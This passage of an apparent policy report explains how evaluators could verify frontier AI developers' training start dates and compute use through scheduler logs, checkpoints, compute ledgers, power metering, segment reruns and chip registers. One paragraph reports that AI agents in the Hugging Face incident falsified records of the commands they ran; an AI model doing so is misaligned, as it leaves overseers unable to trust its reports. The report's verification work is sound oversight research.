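5. Read the code history, in which engineers' software records every change with its author and time. It shows when they settled the final configuration.
6. List the checkpoints by date and trace which earlier checkpoint, if any, each one came from.

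Evaluators should interview staff next, with no manager in the room. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews, Reuters reported. The evaluator might ask a cluster engineer what was running in the last week of February before showing her the log, then ask someone on the training team the same question. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may also mention things to on-site visitors that they would not report through formal channels, including worries they have not raised with management. People misremember dates, though, so interviews are better for explaining records than for replacing them.

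It is hard to decide what to do when the records disagree. Suppose the roadmap and the approval memo both give 1 March as the start date, but the scheduler log shows a 20,000-chip job that began on 24 February under the label "hardware test" and ran for five days. It used 2.4 million chip-hours, about 8% of the planned run, and saved checkpoints. The engineers say they were looking for faulty chips before the real start.

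The engineers' explanation may well be true, because engineers do test large clusters by training on them. The evaluator can settle this by checking how the March job began. Training proceeds in numbered steps, and at ten seconds per step, five days of training is 43,200 steps. If the March job began at step 0 with fresh random weights, that supports the engineers' account. If it loaded the February checkpoint and continued from step 43,200, the run started on 24 February, regardless of how the February job was labelled.

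Sometimes the record that would settle a question will be missing because the company deletes old logs to save space. The evaluator should then report that the question is open and explain why, rather than accept the most likely explanation. METR faced a milder form of this problem in its study of research speed, where much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Dates are easier to determine than causes of acceleration, but only if someone kept a record of the dates.

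### Why separate records are stronger than a summary

Engineering records are better evidence of a run's history than a summary the company writes for the evaluator, because staff keep the records for their own work. A two-page summary would save everyone time and might be accurate, but its author would know exactly what the evaluator was testing, and a mistake in it would not disrupt anyone's work.

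| Record | Who makes it, and why | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster reservation | Capacity planners, so that two teams do not claim the same chips | A team loses its chips, or chips stand idle |
| Scheduler log | The scheduler, to keep track of jobs and charge teams for them | Teams dispute their usage |
| Code history | Engineers, so that they can undo mistakes | Colleagues cannot reproduce the run |
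| Checkpoints | The training program, so that a crashed run can resume | The run cannot resume properly |
| Summary for the evaluator | Staff who know the claim under test | The evaluator may be misled |

Agreement between records helps only to the extent that the records are independent. Suppose each of three records has a 5% chance of showing the wrong start week through honest error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three records' dates come from the same dashboard, the chance is still 5%. The evaluator therefore needs to know where each record's dates come from.

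The calculation doesn't apply to deliberate deception, because one executive could order changes to all the records. Having several records still helps, because the order would have to reach several teams, some of whom would have to damage their own tools to carry it out. More people would know about the deception, and any of them might reveal it in an interview.

In its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, METR distinguished internal materials that already existed from written answers to its questions and from interviews. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on an internal draft and answers to more than two dozen questions. Written answers help evaluators find out where to look, but in a plan check they should lead to records made before the questions were asked.

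Engineering records can also be wrong without any employee intending it. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because software environments had reset or ended early. The agents had also learned to falsify records of the commands they ran, and had done so in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed. Charnock and colleagues, who report both figures, add that internal agents at AI companies may be able to launch training runs. Evaluators should therefore query the scheduler directly instead of accepting an exported file, and compare the results with a record that an agent could not easily alter, such as a protected copy of the log on a separate machine.

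### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

This method could test announcements like the one OpenAI made on 18 August, a month after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Axios covered the announcement in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the model it was preparing to release, the hold ended on 28 August.

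An evaluator checking the two-week pause would first need its exact dates. If it ended on the day of the announcement, it began on 4 August. The scheduler log should then show the relevant jobs stopping around that day and none starting until the 18th. The affected models should have no new checkpoints from those two weeks. A written instruction to the training teams would show that they stopped on purpose.

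The phrase "deployment-focused" leaves room for a false claim. It allows reinforcement learning for research to continue, so a team could keep training much the same model by calling the job research. The evaluator would have to open the reinforcement-learning jobs that kept running and see which weights they updated. If those weights later went into a released model, the research exception would have let the developer continue the training it said it had paused.

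Checking the hold requires different records. To know that it applied to OpenAI's largest planned run, the evaluator needs a roadmap from before the hold that lists the size of every planned run. Otherwise the company could choose a run afterwards and call it the largest. An approval memo from late August should show who lifted the hold and what had changed, and the scheduler log should show the job starting on or after the 28th.

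Even if all this checks out, the hold may not have delayed OpenAI's work. If the cluster for the run was not ready until 27 August, the run could not have started much sooner anyway. Evaluators could settle this with the reservation history and the engineers' readiness reports. The same records would help them assess OpenAI's later statement, which Charnock and colleagues quote, that the incident "temporarily slowed model development" and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

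Outsiders saw the company's statements and the press coverage of them. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI that summer, but to find out what the agents had done, not whether training had stopped. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. A METR employee and a Redwood employee returned for a three-week exercise, published by METR on 22 October, that tested how OpenAI monitors its agents. None of this work confirms or contradicts the pause, but an evaluator could still check it unless OpenAI has deleted the logs.

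### Can six people cover a frontier developer?

Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag the day after Anthropic's announcement that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Six people who have to read risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results while designing their own evaluations will spend most of their time keeping up. In his experience of security audits, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to check, but their work gives no real assurance about the rest.

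Earlier visits support him. Two people needed three weeks to test OpenAI's agent monitoring, which is six person-weeks for one system. Six full-time evaluators have 78 person-weeks in a quarter, enough for 13 such exercises if they do nothing else. Investigations can also take longer than planned. The summer visit to OpenAI was supposed to last two days and took six. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

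One evaluator can check when a single declared run began by following the six steps above. This still takes a few days that the team could spend assessing dangerous capabilities or security, and METR might reasonably decide that those matter more.

Confirming that no other run began takes more work, but an evaluator can reduce it by sampling hours of chip use rather than jobs. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips runs 50,000 jobs in six weeks, and one of them is a hidden training run that uses 20,000 chips throughout. An evaluator who opens 100 jobs at random has a 0.2% chance of finding it. If the evaluator instead picks a random chip and a random hour, and traces what that chip was doing, each pick has a 20% chance of hitting the hidden run. The chance of hitting it at least once in 20 picks is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Splitting the run into hundreds of small jobs with harmless names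 would not lower that chance, because the run would still occupy as many chips.

An early start is harder to catch. If the hidden run occupies the chips for only one week of the six, it takes up 3.3% of the total chip time, and the evaluator needs 89 picks for a 95% chance of hitting it. At two hours per pick, that is 178 hours, or about four and a half weeks for one person and less than a week for six. The method fails if the evaluator picks the hidden run but accepts a false explanation of it, or if the run uses chips that the developer never listed.

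More staff would help with everything else. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to expand the supply of evaluators, and they suggest involving several organisations when one lacks the expertise. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation. A tenth of one company's share, $20 million a year, would pay for 40 evaluators at a full cost of $500,000 each. But Anthropic listed Accenture's tasks as testing models, assessing their alignment and trying out their safeguards. A much larger team could still leave the start date unchecked unless its tasks also included examining job logs and chip reservations.

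## Accounting for declared compute

Even a large team of evaluators can't inspect every job that a frontier developer runs. With compute accounting, they calculate how much computation the developer's chips could have done and subtract the work the developer can show it did, as in the earlier six-week example. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden run, they don't need to know what every chip was doing.

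The total comes from one formula:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The peak is the manufacturer's advertised speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed the chips sustain on real work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out the same formula for cloud companies, which would apply it to each customer using allocation logs, bills and usage records.

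Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Now suppose the verifier can explain 95% of what this fleet does over a whole year. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running for 31,536,000 seconds:

5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about one and a half times the example run of 60 days on 20,000 chips. The calculation assumes that the developer can pool the unexplained time. Idle periods of ten minutes spread over many clusters would be much less useful for training.

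### Why utilisation is the weak point

A verifier can count chips and look up their peak speed, but utilisation is harder to determine. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software, and note that training commonly reaches about 50%.

Suppose the developer declares that one training job of 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP used all 100,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation. That accounts for 144 million chip-hours, the fleet's entire supply. If utilisation was actually 50%, the same job would have needed only 115.2 million chip-hours, leaving 28.8 million, enough for a hidden 60-day run on 20,000 chips.

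Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier assume efficient work:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

This catches the developer that secretly reached 50%. It also casts suspicion on an honest developer that ran at 40%, because 28.8 million of its chip-hours are left unexplained. Baker and colleagues would reduce such false alarms by using the best utilisation achievable in practice and by helping slow developers reach it, possibly with compensation.

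An easier check for an evaluator inside the company is to run the declared program for ten minutes on the same cluster and time it. The engineers could have slowed the program on purpose, so the evaluator should also compare its speed with the company's earlier runs.

### From a chip inventory to a workload ledger

An inventory lists the developer's chips by serial number and site, and a workload ledger records what each of them did. A verifier can get from one to the other in five steps:

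1. Visit the sites and check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory. Chips missing from the inventory altogether need other methods, which the next section covers.
2. Multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period to get the supply of chip-hours.
3. Have the developer assign every chip-hour to a job, with its start and end times, type, code version, starting weights and resulting weights.
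4. Compare the totals with a measurement that doesn't come from the developer's scheduler, such as electricity meters on the units that supply power to the servers.
5. Pick entries at random and test whether they are true.

For the same fleet over 60 days, a ledger might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared pretraining run | 28.8 million | 20% |
| Answering customers | 64.8 million | 45% |
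| Reinforcement learning and experiments | 36.0 million | 25% |
| Idle or under repair | 8.64 million | 6% |
| No matching job | 5.76 million | 4% |
| Total | 144 million | 100% |

This ledger has 5.76 million chip-hours with no matching job, a fifth of the 28.8 million that a second run would need. If its other entries are true, the ledger rules out a complete hidden run, but the unmatched chip-hours would be enough for the first twelve days of one.

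Idle time would account for another eighteen days, although a power meter can help check this because idle chips draw far less power. Experiments are harder to check, because a developer could hide a large run among thousands of small jobs. The starting and resulting weights in step 3 let the verifier link jobs that continued training the same model.

### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

Much of this work goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which described how governments could enforce rules on large training runs by inspecting a small sample of chips. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from 2022.

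In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would pause the chip at random moments, copy the model weights from memory and store a hash of them. If the timing were predictable, the developer could swap in other weights just before each copy. Developers would also keep a training transcript for every run, containing the settings, the data in order and the checkpoints. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript showing how they were trained. A registry of chip owners would stop anyone from secretly stockpiling chips.

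One inspection can reveal a chip's earlier activity because the chip keeps its hashes. Shavit assumed that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. Suppose a developer starts a run a week early on 20,000 of its 100,000 chips. A randomly chosen chip has a 20% chance of belonging to the run and a 50% chance of having saved a snapshot during that week, so each inspection has about a 10% chance of finding evidence. Twenty-two inspections would raise that chance to 90%.

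Nobody can do this yet, because the firmware is only a proposal. Shavit also listed several obstacles. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would need to look for signs of tampering. Many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already on the market lacked the necessary security features. The same chips are used for other work, such as climate modelling, which firmware could not easily distinguish from training.

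Shavit suggested that developers register a hash of the settings and training data when a run starts. This part of the proposal needs no special chips and is directly useful for checking plans. Because the developer commits before the weights exist, it can't later invent a transcript to fit the weights found on a chip. A company that already registers hashes of its plans could register these hashes too.

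### Rerunning recorded segments

A training transcript may be false, and repeating a whole run to check it would take as much compute as the original. Shavit adapted a test that needs less compute from earlier research on proving who trained a model. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one, repeats the recorded training steps on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The developer's secrets can stay inside a cluster that both sides trust. That arrangement is a matter for joint technical bodies.

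The two results will rarely match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. The verifier therefore accepts small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies the idea to customers checking a provider's training and inference, requires exact matches for stored data and allows a tolerance for recomputed numbers. A verifier can check each block of work separately, so it can rerun many at once.

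The number of segments to rerun follows from the same calculation as the random picks of chip time in the previous section. If a fraction f of the segments is false, n independent picks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of segments are false, the chance that 150 random picks include at least one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. This doesn't depend on the record's length, so a record ten times as long needs no more picks. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use the same formula for records of data-centre traffic. They calculate that if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 picks would detect it with 96% confidence.

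The 95% chance of success holds only if the verifier recognises every false segment it picks. If it recognises half of them, 150 picks give a 78% chance, and the verifier would need about 300 to reach 95%.

Rerunning declared training will probably miss some false declarations. Shavit cites later papers whose methods fooled the original rerunning test. Baker and colleagues describe a program that appears to train a model but copies in finished weights hidden in its "data". Rerunning that program would reproduce the later checkpoint perfectly, so the verifier has to examine the code as well.

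Random picks are also unlikely to find a single false join. Suppose a developer splices the records of two runs into one 60-day record with 1,440 hourly segments. Only the segment with the join is false, so 150 random picks have about a 10% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues recommend running a test that takes little compute on every segment, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights.

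The most important check on a declared start date is of the initial weights, because a developer could present weights trained in February as the starting point of a new run on 1 March. Shavit proposes requiring initial weights to be generated from a known random-number generator and a short seed, which anyone can check.

Baker and colleagues add that work that depends on a number from the verifier, such as a training seed, must have happened after the verifier supplied it. If the verifier issued the seed on 1 March, the declared run could not have begun before then. The developer could still have trained a model the same way from another seed in February, but it could not pass that model off as the declared one.

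Rerunning 150 one-hour segments on 20,000 chips takes 3 million chip-hours, over 10% of the original run. Ten-minute segments would cut this to 500,000 chip-hours, but the developer would have to save 8,640 checkpoints, and Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes.

Rerunning segments of declared work tests whether that work is correct, but it can't detect an undeclared run, which has no segments in the record to pick. Checking that the record is complete depends on whether the ledger accounts for all the chip-hours.

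### Telling training from inference by its electricity

A developer that wanted to hide a training run could list it as inference, but the two usually draw power in different patterns. In most large training runs, thousands of chips finish a step together, exchange results and begin the next, so their power use rises and falls regularly. During inference, power use varies with customers' requests.

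*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two studies that trained classifiers on labelled examples to tell the two apart. The classifiers were right 97% and 98% of the time. Against some disguises that weren't in their training examples, detection fell to 43% in one study and as low as 48% in the other, where an additional test raised it to at least 98%.

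Kimpson tried a method that needs no examples of cheating. A clamp around a power cable recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. A program learned what declared work looked like (idling, reading prompts and generating text) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It caught all 188 episodes of training inserted between inference jobs, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

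One false alarm is weak evidence of the true rate, but at the rate it implies, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once.

The recording of declared work is a more serious weakness. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss all the hidden training in one test. The monitor gave no sign of failing and still caught ordinary training, so a simple trial would not have exposed the problem. Somebody would have to supervise the recording. The experiment also used one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt the disguises to the detector.

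Meters on a whole data centre would be less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this approach on simulated data. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated it. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day.

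In small-scale training, this disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. At that rate, a hidden run of 28.8 million chip-hours would grow to between 56 and 106 million, which would be very hard to hide in a ledger of 144 million. If the simulation's results hold in real data centres, metering and accounting would work better together than either does alone.

Neither method can identify which model the chips are training. Frontier developers train models all the time, so detecting training at Anthropic in December would not show that the company had started training the next Claude. Meters are useful where a developer has declared that a particular site will do no training.

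### Measuring the network and limiting it

Network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines, could reveal more about what a job is doing. Baker and colleagues found that the best places to put them are the hardest to reach. Connections between chips carry terabytes a second through proprietary hardware. Connections between servers are slower and easier to tap, but copying everything would still fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so the taps could keep only samples. According to Baker and colleagues, how to use such data to show that a cluster ran only the declared program is still an unsolved problem.

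Cankaya and colleagues would put the taps where a data centre connects to outside networks. Their proposed device hashes all traffic in and out, and the verifier can later demand the data behind any hash. It also removes ways for an operator to hide messages, such as in unused fields or the timing of packets. This would make it difficult to get the results of a hidden run out of the data centre, but it would not stop the run itself. A developer could still start training early and keep the weights inside.

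A limit on data flow could prevent some training. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that each chip calculates for the model's weights, while inference mostly sends text, which is much less data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and a very slow connection to everything else. Based on the figures above, such a group would need about 26 years to complete the 20,000-chip run by itself.

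The connection could be very slow. If each of the 128 chips writes 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second at four bytes each, the group sends out about 0.5 megabytes a second. Gradients for a model with 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending one set at that rate would take four and a half days. But the limit on the connection's speed has to be tight. Cankaya and colleagues note that streaming formats add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, and a limit that allowed for this would let the gradients through in about two hours.

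Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough to build such limits, and that verifiers would not need to see any code. They also warn that engineers are getting better at training across scattered groups of chips, which would weaken the limits over time. Chips that can only do inference would be a stronger barrier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's report, says that today's inference chips would probably be inefficient at pretraining, but that a determined state might use them anyway.

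### Secure hardware, and what exists by late 2026

Low-level software on the chips could also sign a record of every job, with secure boot ensuring that only approved versions of that software run. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without revealing the data to each other. Nvidia and other chip designers already offer versions of this technology.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chip security technology would withstand an attack by a determined state. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

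Attaching a separate secure processor to each existing chip could avoid the need to replace the chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, expert estimates for developing hardware that rival states would trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

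Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two groups that have moved from writing papers to building and running hardware. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines rerunning with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures as well as its successes. The account is the builders' own and gives no results.

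| Method | Stage by late 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensor on a chip | Laboratory test | One H200, by Kimpson |
| Power meter for a data centre | Simulation | Kimpson and colleagues |
| Rerunning with network taps | Pilot under construction | One rack, at Amodo |
| Attacks on verification equipment | Testbed running | H100 servers, at Lucid Computing |
| Confidential computing | On sale; tried for safety tests | UK AI Security Institute, with Anthropic |
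| Snapshots by firmware | Proposal | Shavit |
| Hashing traffic at the boundary | Proposal | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Limits on data flow | Proposal | Scher and Thiergart |

None of these trials took place on a cluster that was training a frontier model. Most of the designs also aim for more assurance than a check on a single company needs, because they have to work between states that expect each other to cheat. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. An evaluator who can read the scheduler log, check the power meters and time a program on the developer's own cluster could do a rough version of compute accounting today.

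### How reinforcement learning blurs the categories

The ledger above has separate entries for training and inference, but reinforcement learning involves both. The model first generates attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the model's weights, which is training.

By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per model weight, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on one attempt in four, the model generates four tokens for every token used in training, so generation takes about eight operations per weight and training takes about six. Generation also uses chips less efficiently. At 10% utilisation for generation and 40% for training, generation takes about 84% of the chip time.

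In a reinforcement-learning run, chips that only write attempts do much the same work as chips that serve customers, apart from occasionally loading new weights. A classifier could therefore label most of the run as inference. Kimpson's recordings did not include reinforcement learning, so the high detection rates may not apply to it. Electricity meters would also have been a poor test of OpenAI's August pause, because chips writing attempts for a training run could have been mistaken for chips serving customers.

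Classifying jobs by what happens to their output would be better. If the developer uses that output to adjust any model's weights, the job counts as training. The label may have to change later, because a developer can store a model's answers and train another model on them months later. SemiAnalysis said that Anthropic used its unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus in much this way to improve a smaller model. The ledger should record where the developer stores the output of each large inference job, and the developer should amend the entry if it later trains on that output.

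A compute ceiling needs to specify which chip time counts toward it. A reinforcement-learning run that occupies 20,000 chips for 30 days uses 14.4 million chip-hours, but about 2.3 million of them count if the ceiling covers only the time spent adjusting weights.

Rerunning training is also harder when the model writes its training data during the run, because the developer can't commit to the data early, as Shavit proposes. The same problem affects one of Baker and colleagues' defences against false transcripts, which requires the data to be in a random order. A verifier could instead regenerate a sample of the model's attempts and check that they match the record. Baker and colleagues believe exact matches are feasible if the developer records its random seeds, keeps the same inputs grouped together and uses arithmetic that always rounds the same way. For agents that search the web or run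 other programs, the developer would also have to save every reply they received.

### From past use to future use

Reruns, meters and ledgers only cover work that chips have already done. The best technical evidence about planned work is in compute reservations.

There is little published research on using reservations as forecasts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes the closest system, in which developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would check for that notice before granting access to large amounts of compute. This could work for rented chips, but a developer that owns its clusters wouldn't need a cloud company's approval.

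Suppose a developer promises to start a 60-day run on 10 January. In December, an evaluator finds a booking for 20,000 chips from that date. The booking makes a January start more likely, but the developer could cancel it or start earlier on other chips. The evaluator can use the developer's record to judge how reliable the booking is. If nine of the developer's last twelve large bookings began within a week of the booked date, a January start is likely but far from certain.

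The ledger can cover the weeks before then. If 94,000 of the 100,000 chips are busy with work that the evaluator has sampled, an early start on 20,000 chips would take at least 14,000 of them off their current jobs. A ledger updated daily would show this within a day. The half-yearly reports that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes for cloud companies would be adequate for totals but much too slow to detect an early start.

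Once the run is under way, the evaluator can compare its pace with the plan. The example plan allowed 30.24 million chip-hours, including the tolerance. At 20,000 chips, the run should have used 9.6 million by day 20. If the ledger shows 11.52 million, the developer is using 24,000 chips, and at that rate the run would use 34.56 million over the planned sixty days. The developer may be on course to exceed the limit, or it may intend to finish ten days early, at 28.8 million. The evaluator can check whether the reservation for those chips ends on day 50 or day 60.

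## Looking for compute that was never declared

These checks all start from the developer's own list of chips. Even a perfect audit of the 100,000 chips in the earlier ledger would miss another 20,000 that the developer rented and left off the list, and those would be enough for the example run.

### Why chips go missing from a list

Developers can leave chips out of a declaration without meaning to deceive, because it is often unclear which chips count as theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute exists and who has it. Both companies rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A list of only the chips they own would miss most of the chips they use, so a declaration has to cover every chip the developer can use.

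Compute is harder to count when a developer's partners also run its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells access to them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this capacity at up to about 25% of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic pays for the chips on which its cloud partners run Claude, whereas OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's. If each company simply followed its accounts, Anthropic would declare its partners' chips and OpenAI would not, though both would be declaring honestly. Affiliates raise a similar question, since Google DeepMind shares its parent company's chips with Google's advertising and search businesses.

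American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent capacity outside China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips but not which country they are in, and it leaves out smuggled chips. Older chips are also easy to overlook. Many from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, but Epoch's sales counts begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers.

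Finally, a developer may spread one training run over several locations. Scher and Thiergart warn that small or medium-sized sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could carry out a large run together. A verifier who ignores small sites may therefore miss a large run. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split runs this way with little loss of efficiency. They chose that assumption to make their proposals harder to defeat, so it is not evidence that anyone can do it today.

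### Ten methods and who has to cooperate

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) set out an early framework for finding undeclared data centres and training runs. It sorts ten methods by the cooperation each one needs.

| Who has to cooperate | Methods |
|---|---|
| Nobody in the suspected country's government | Satellite and aerial imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
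| The suspected country, by admitting inspectors | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Chip makers, under an agreement on hardware | Chips that report their location, chips that report forbidden uses |

Wasil and colleagues consider how states could check one another. A nonprofit evaluator has no customs records, but a government checking a company on its own territory could order inspections that a foreign state might refuse. The paper describes each method, along with a precedent and a way it could fail, but does not measure how often the methods would succeed.

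Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, took up part of that question by asking at what size each method stops working. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the attention had gone to supervising chips at known locations, and less to finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the amount of compute that matters shrinks.

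### Satellites, heat and electricity

Analysts search satellite images for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Together these distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Infrared images can also show heat, and thermal video from a drone can help show when a site has started operating.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Analysts commonly convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by their peak speed. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its small size. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container.

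The 10 MW limit comes from a single study of a computer program that sorts satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Larger data centres can also be hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. At Epoch's estimate of 871 watts per chip, 20,000 chips would need about 17 MW. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as data centres pack more power into the same space.

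Electricity records are another way to find a site. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's demand stays nearly flat. A building that used 7,200 megawatt-hours over 30 days had an average load of 10 MW. Data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity, so if this building is a data centre, its capacity might be 12.5 to 17 MW.

Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly flat demand, and US officials have identified 137 mining sites with an estimated 10,275 MW between them. A load of 0.1 MW, enough for 100 H100s, would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. The records also depend on utilities' cooperation, and grid data may understate the size of a site that generates some of its own power.

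### Following the chips

A verifier can start from the number of chips that manufacturers sold instead of looking for buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates this number from company revenue, chip prices and direct disclosures. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Epoch is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. The estimates count chips that are ready for installation, which may not go into use for weeks or months.

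The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten read Epoch's data as showing that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known owner. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even a known owner may not have disclosed where its chips are.

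A register of chip owners, which Shavit also proposed, would replace much of this estimation with records. Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number and buyer, and every later owner would report a sale or a move. The verifier could then compare the register with a developer's declaration, chip by chip. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the supply chain is narrow. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. The register would miss sales and moves made before it opened, so older chips would have to be added through declarations and inspections.

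Newer chips could also report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers around the world. The check relies on a secret key inside each chip, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Cloud providers have more direct evidence about rented chips in their allocation logs and bills. If a developer says it rents from three providers, asking those three will show whether the declared rentals are correct, but the verifier must also ask providers the developer did not name to find out whether the list is complete. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of tracked AI compute at the end of 2025, so requests to these five companies would cover a lot of it. The remaining 29% is still more than 4 million H100-equivalents, given the world total of over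 15 million in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

Cloud records can also count the same chips twice. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them to its own customers, so both companies may report them. A provider may also not realise that a customer is renting on behalf of a frontier developer, so providers need to know who controls each large account. Payment records can help them check.

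### Inspections and people

An inspector checking serial numbers against the inventory may find a chip that should be listed but isn't, which proves that the declaration is incomplete. But inspectors need to know which site to visit, so visits are better for testing suspicions than for raising them. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site. It is also easier to find chips than to determine what they were used for. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run.

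Employees may know about a site that has not shown up in satellite images or utility records. If 30 people know about a hidden cluster and each has a 5% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. With 10 people, it is about 40%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful in a team chosen for its loyalty. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

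Money can make people more willing to report. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds. Their information led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in whistleblower awards.

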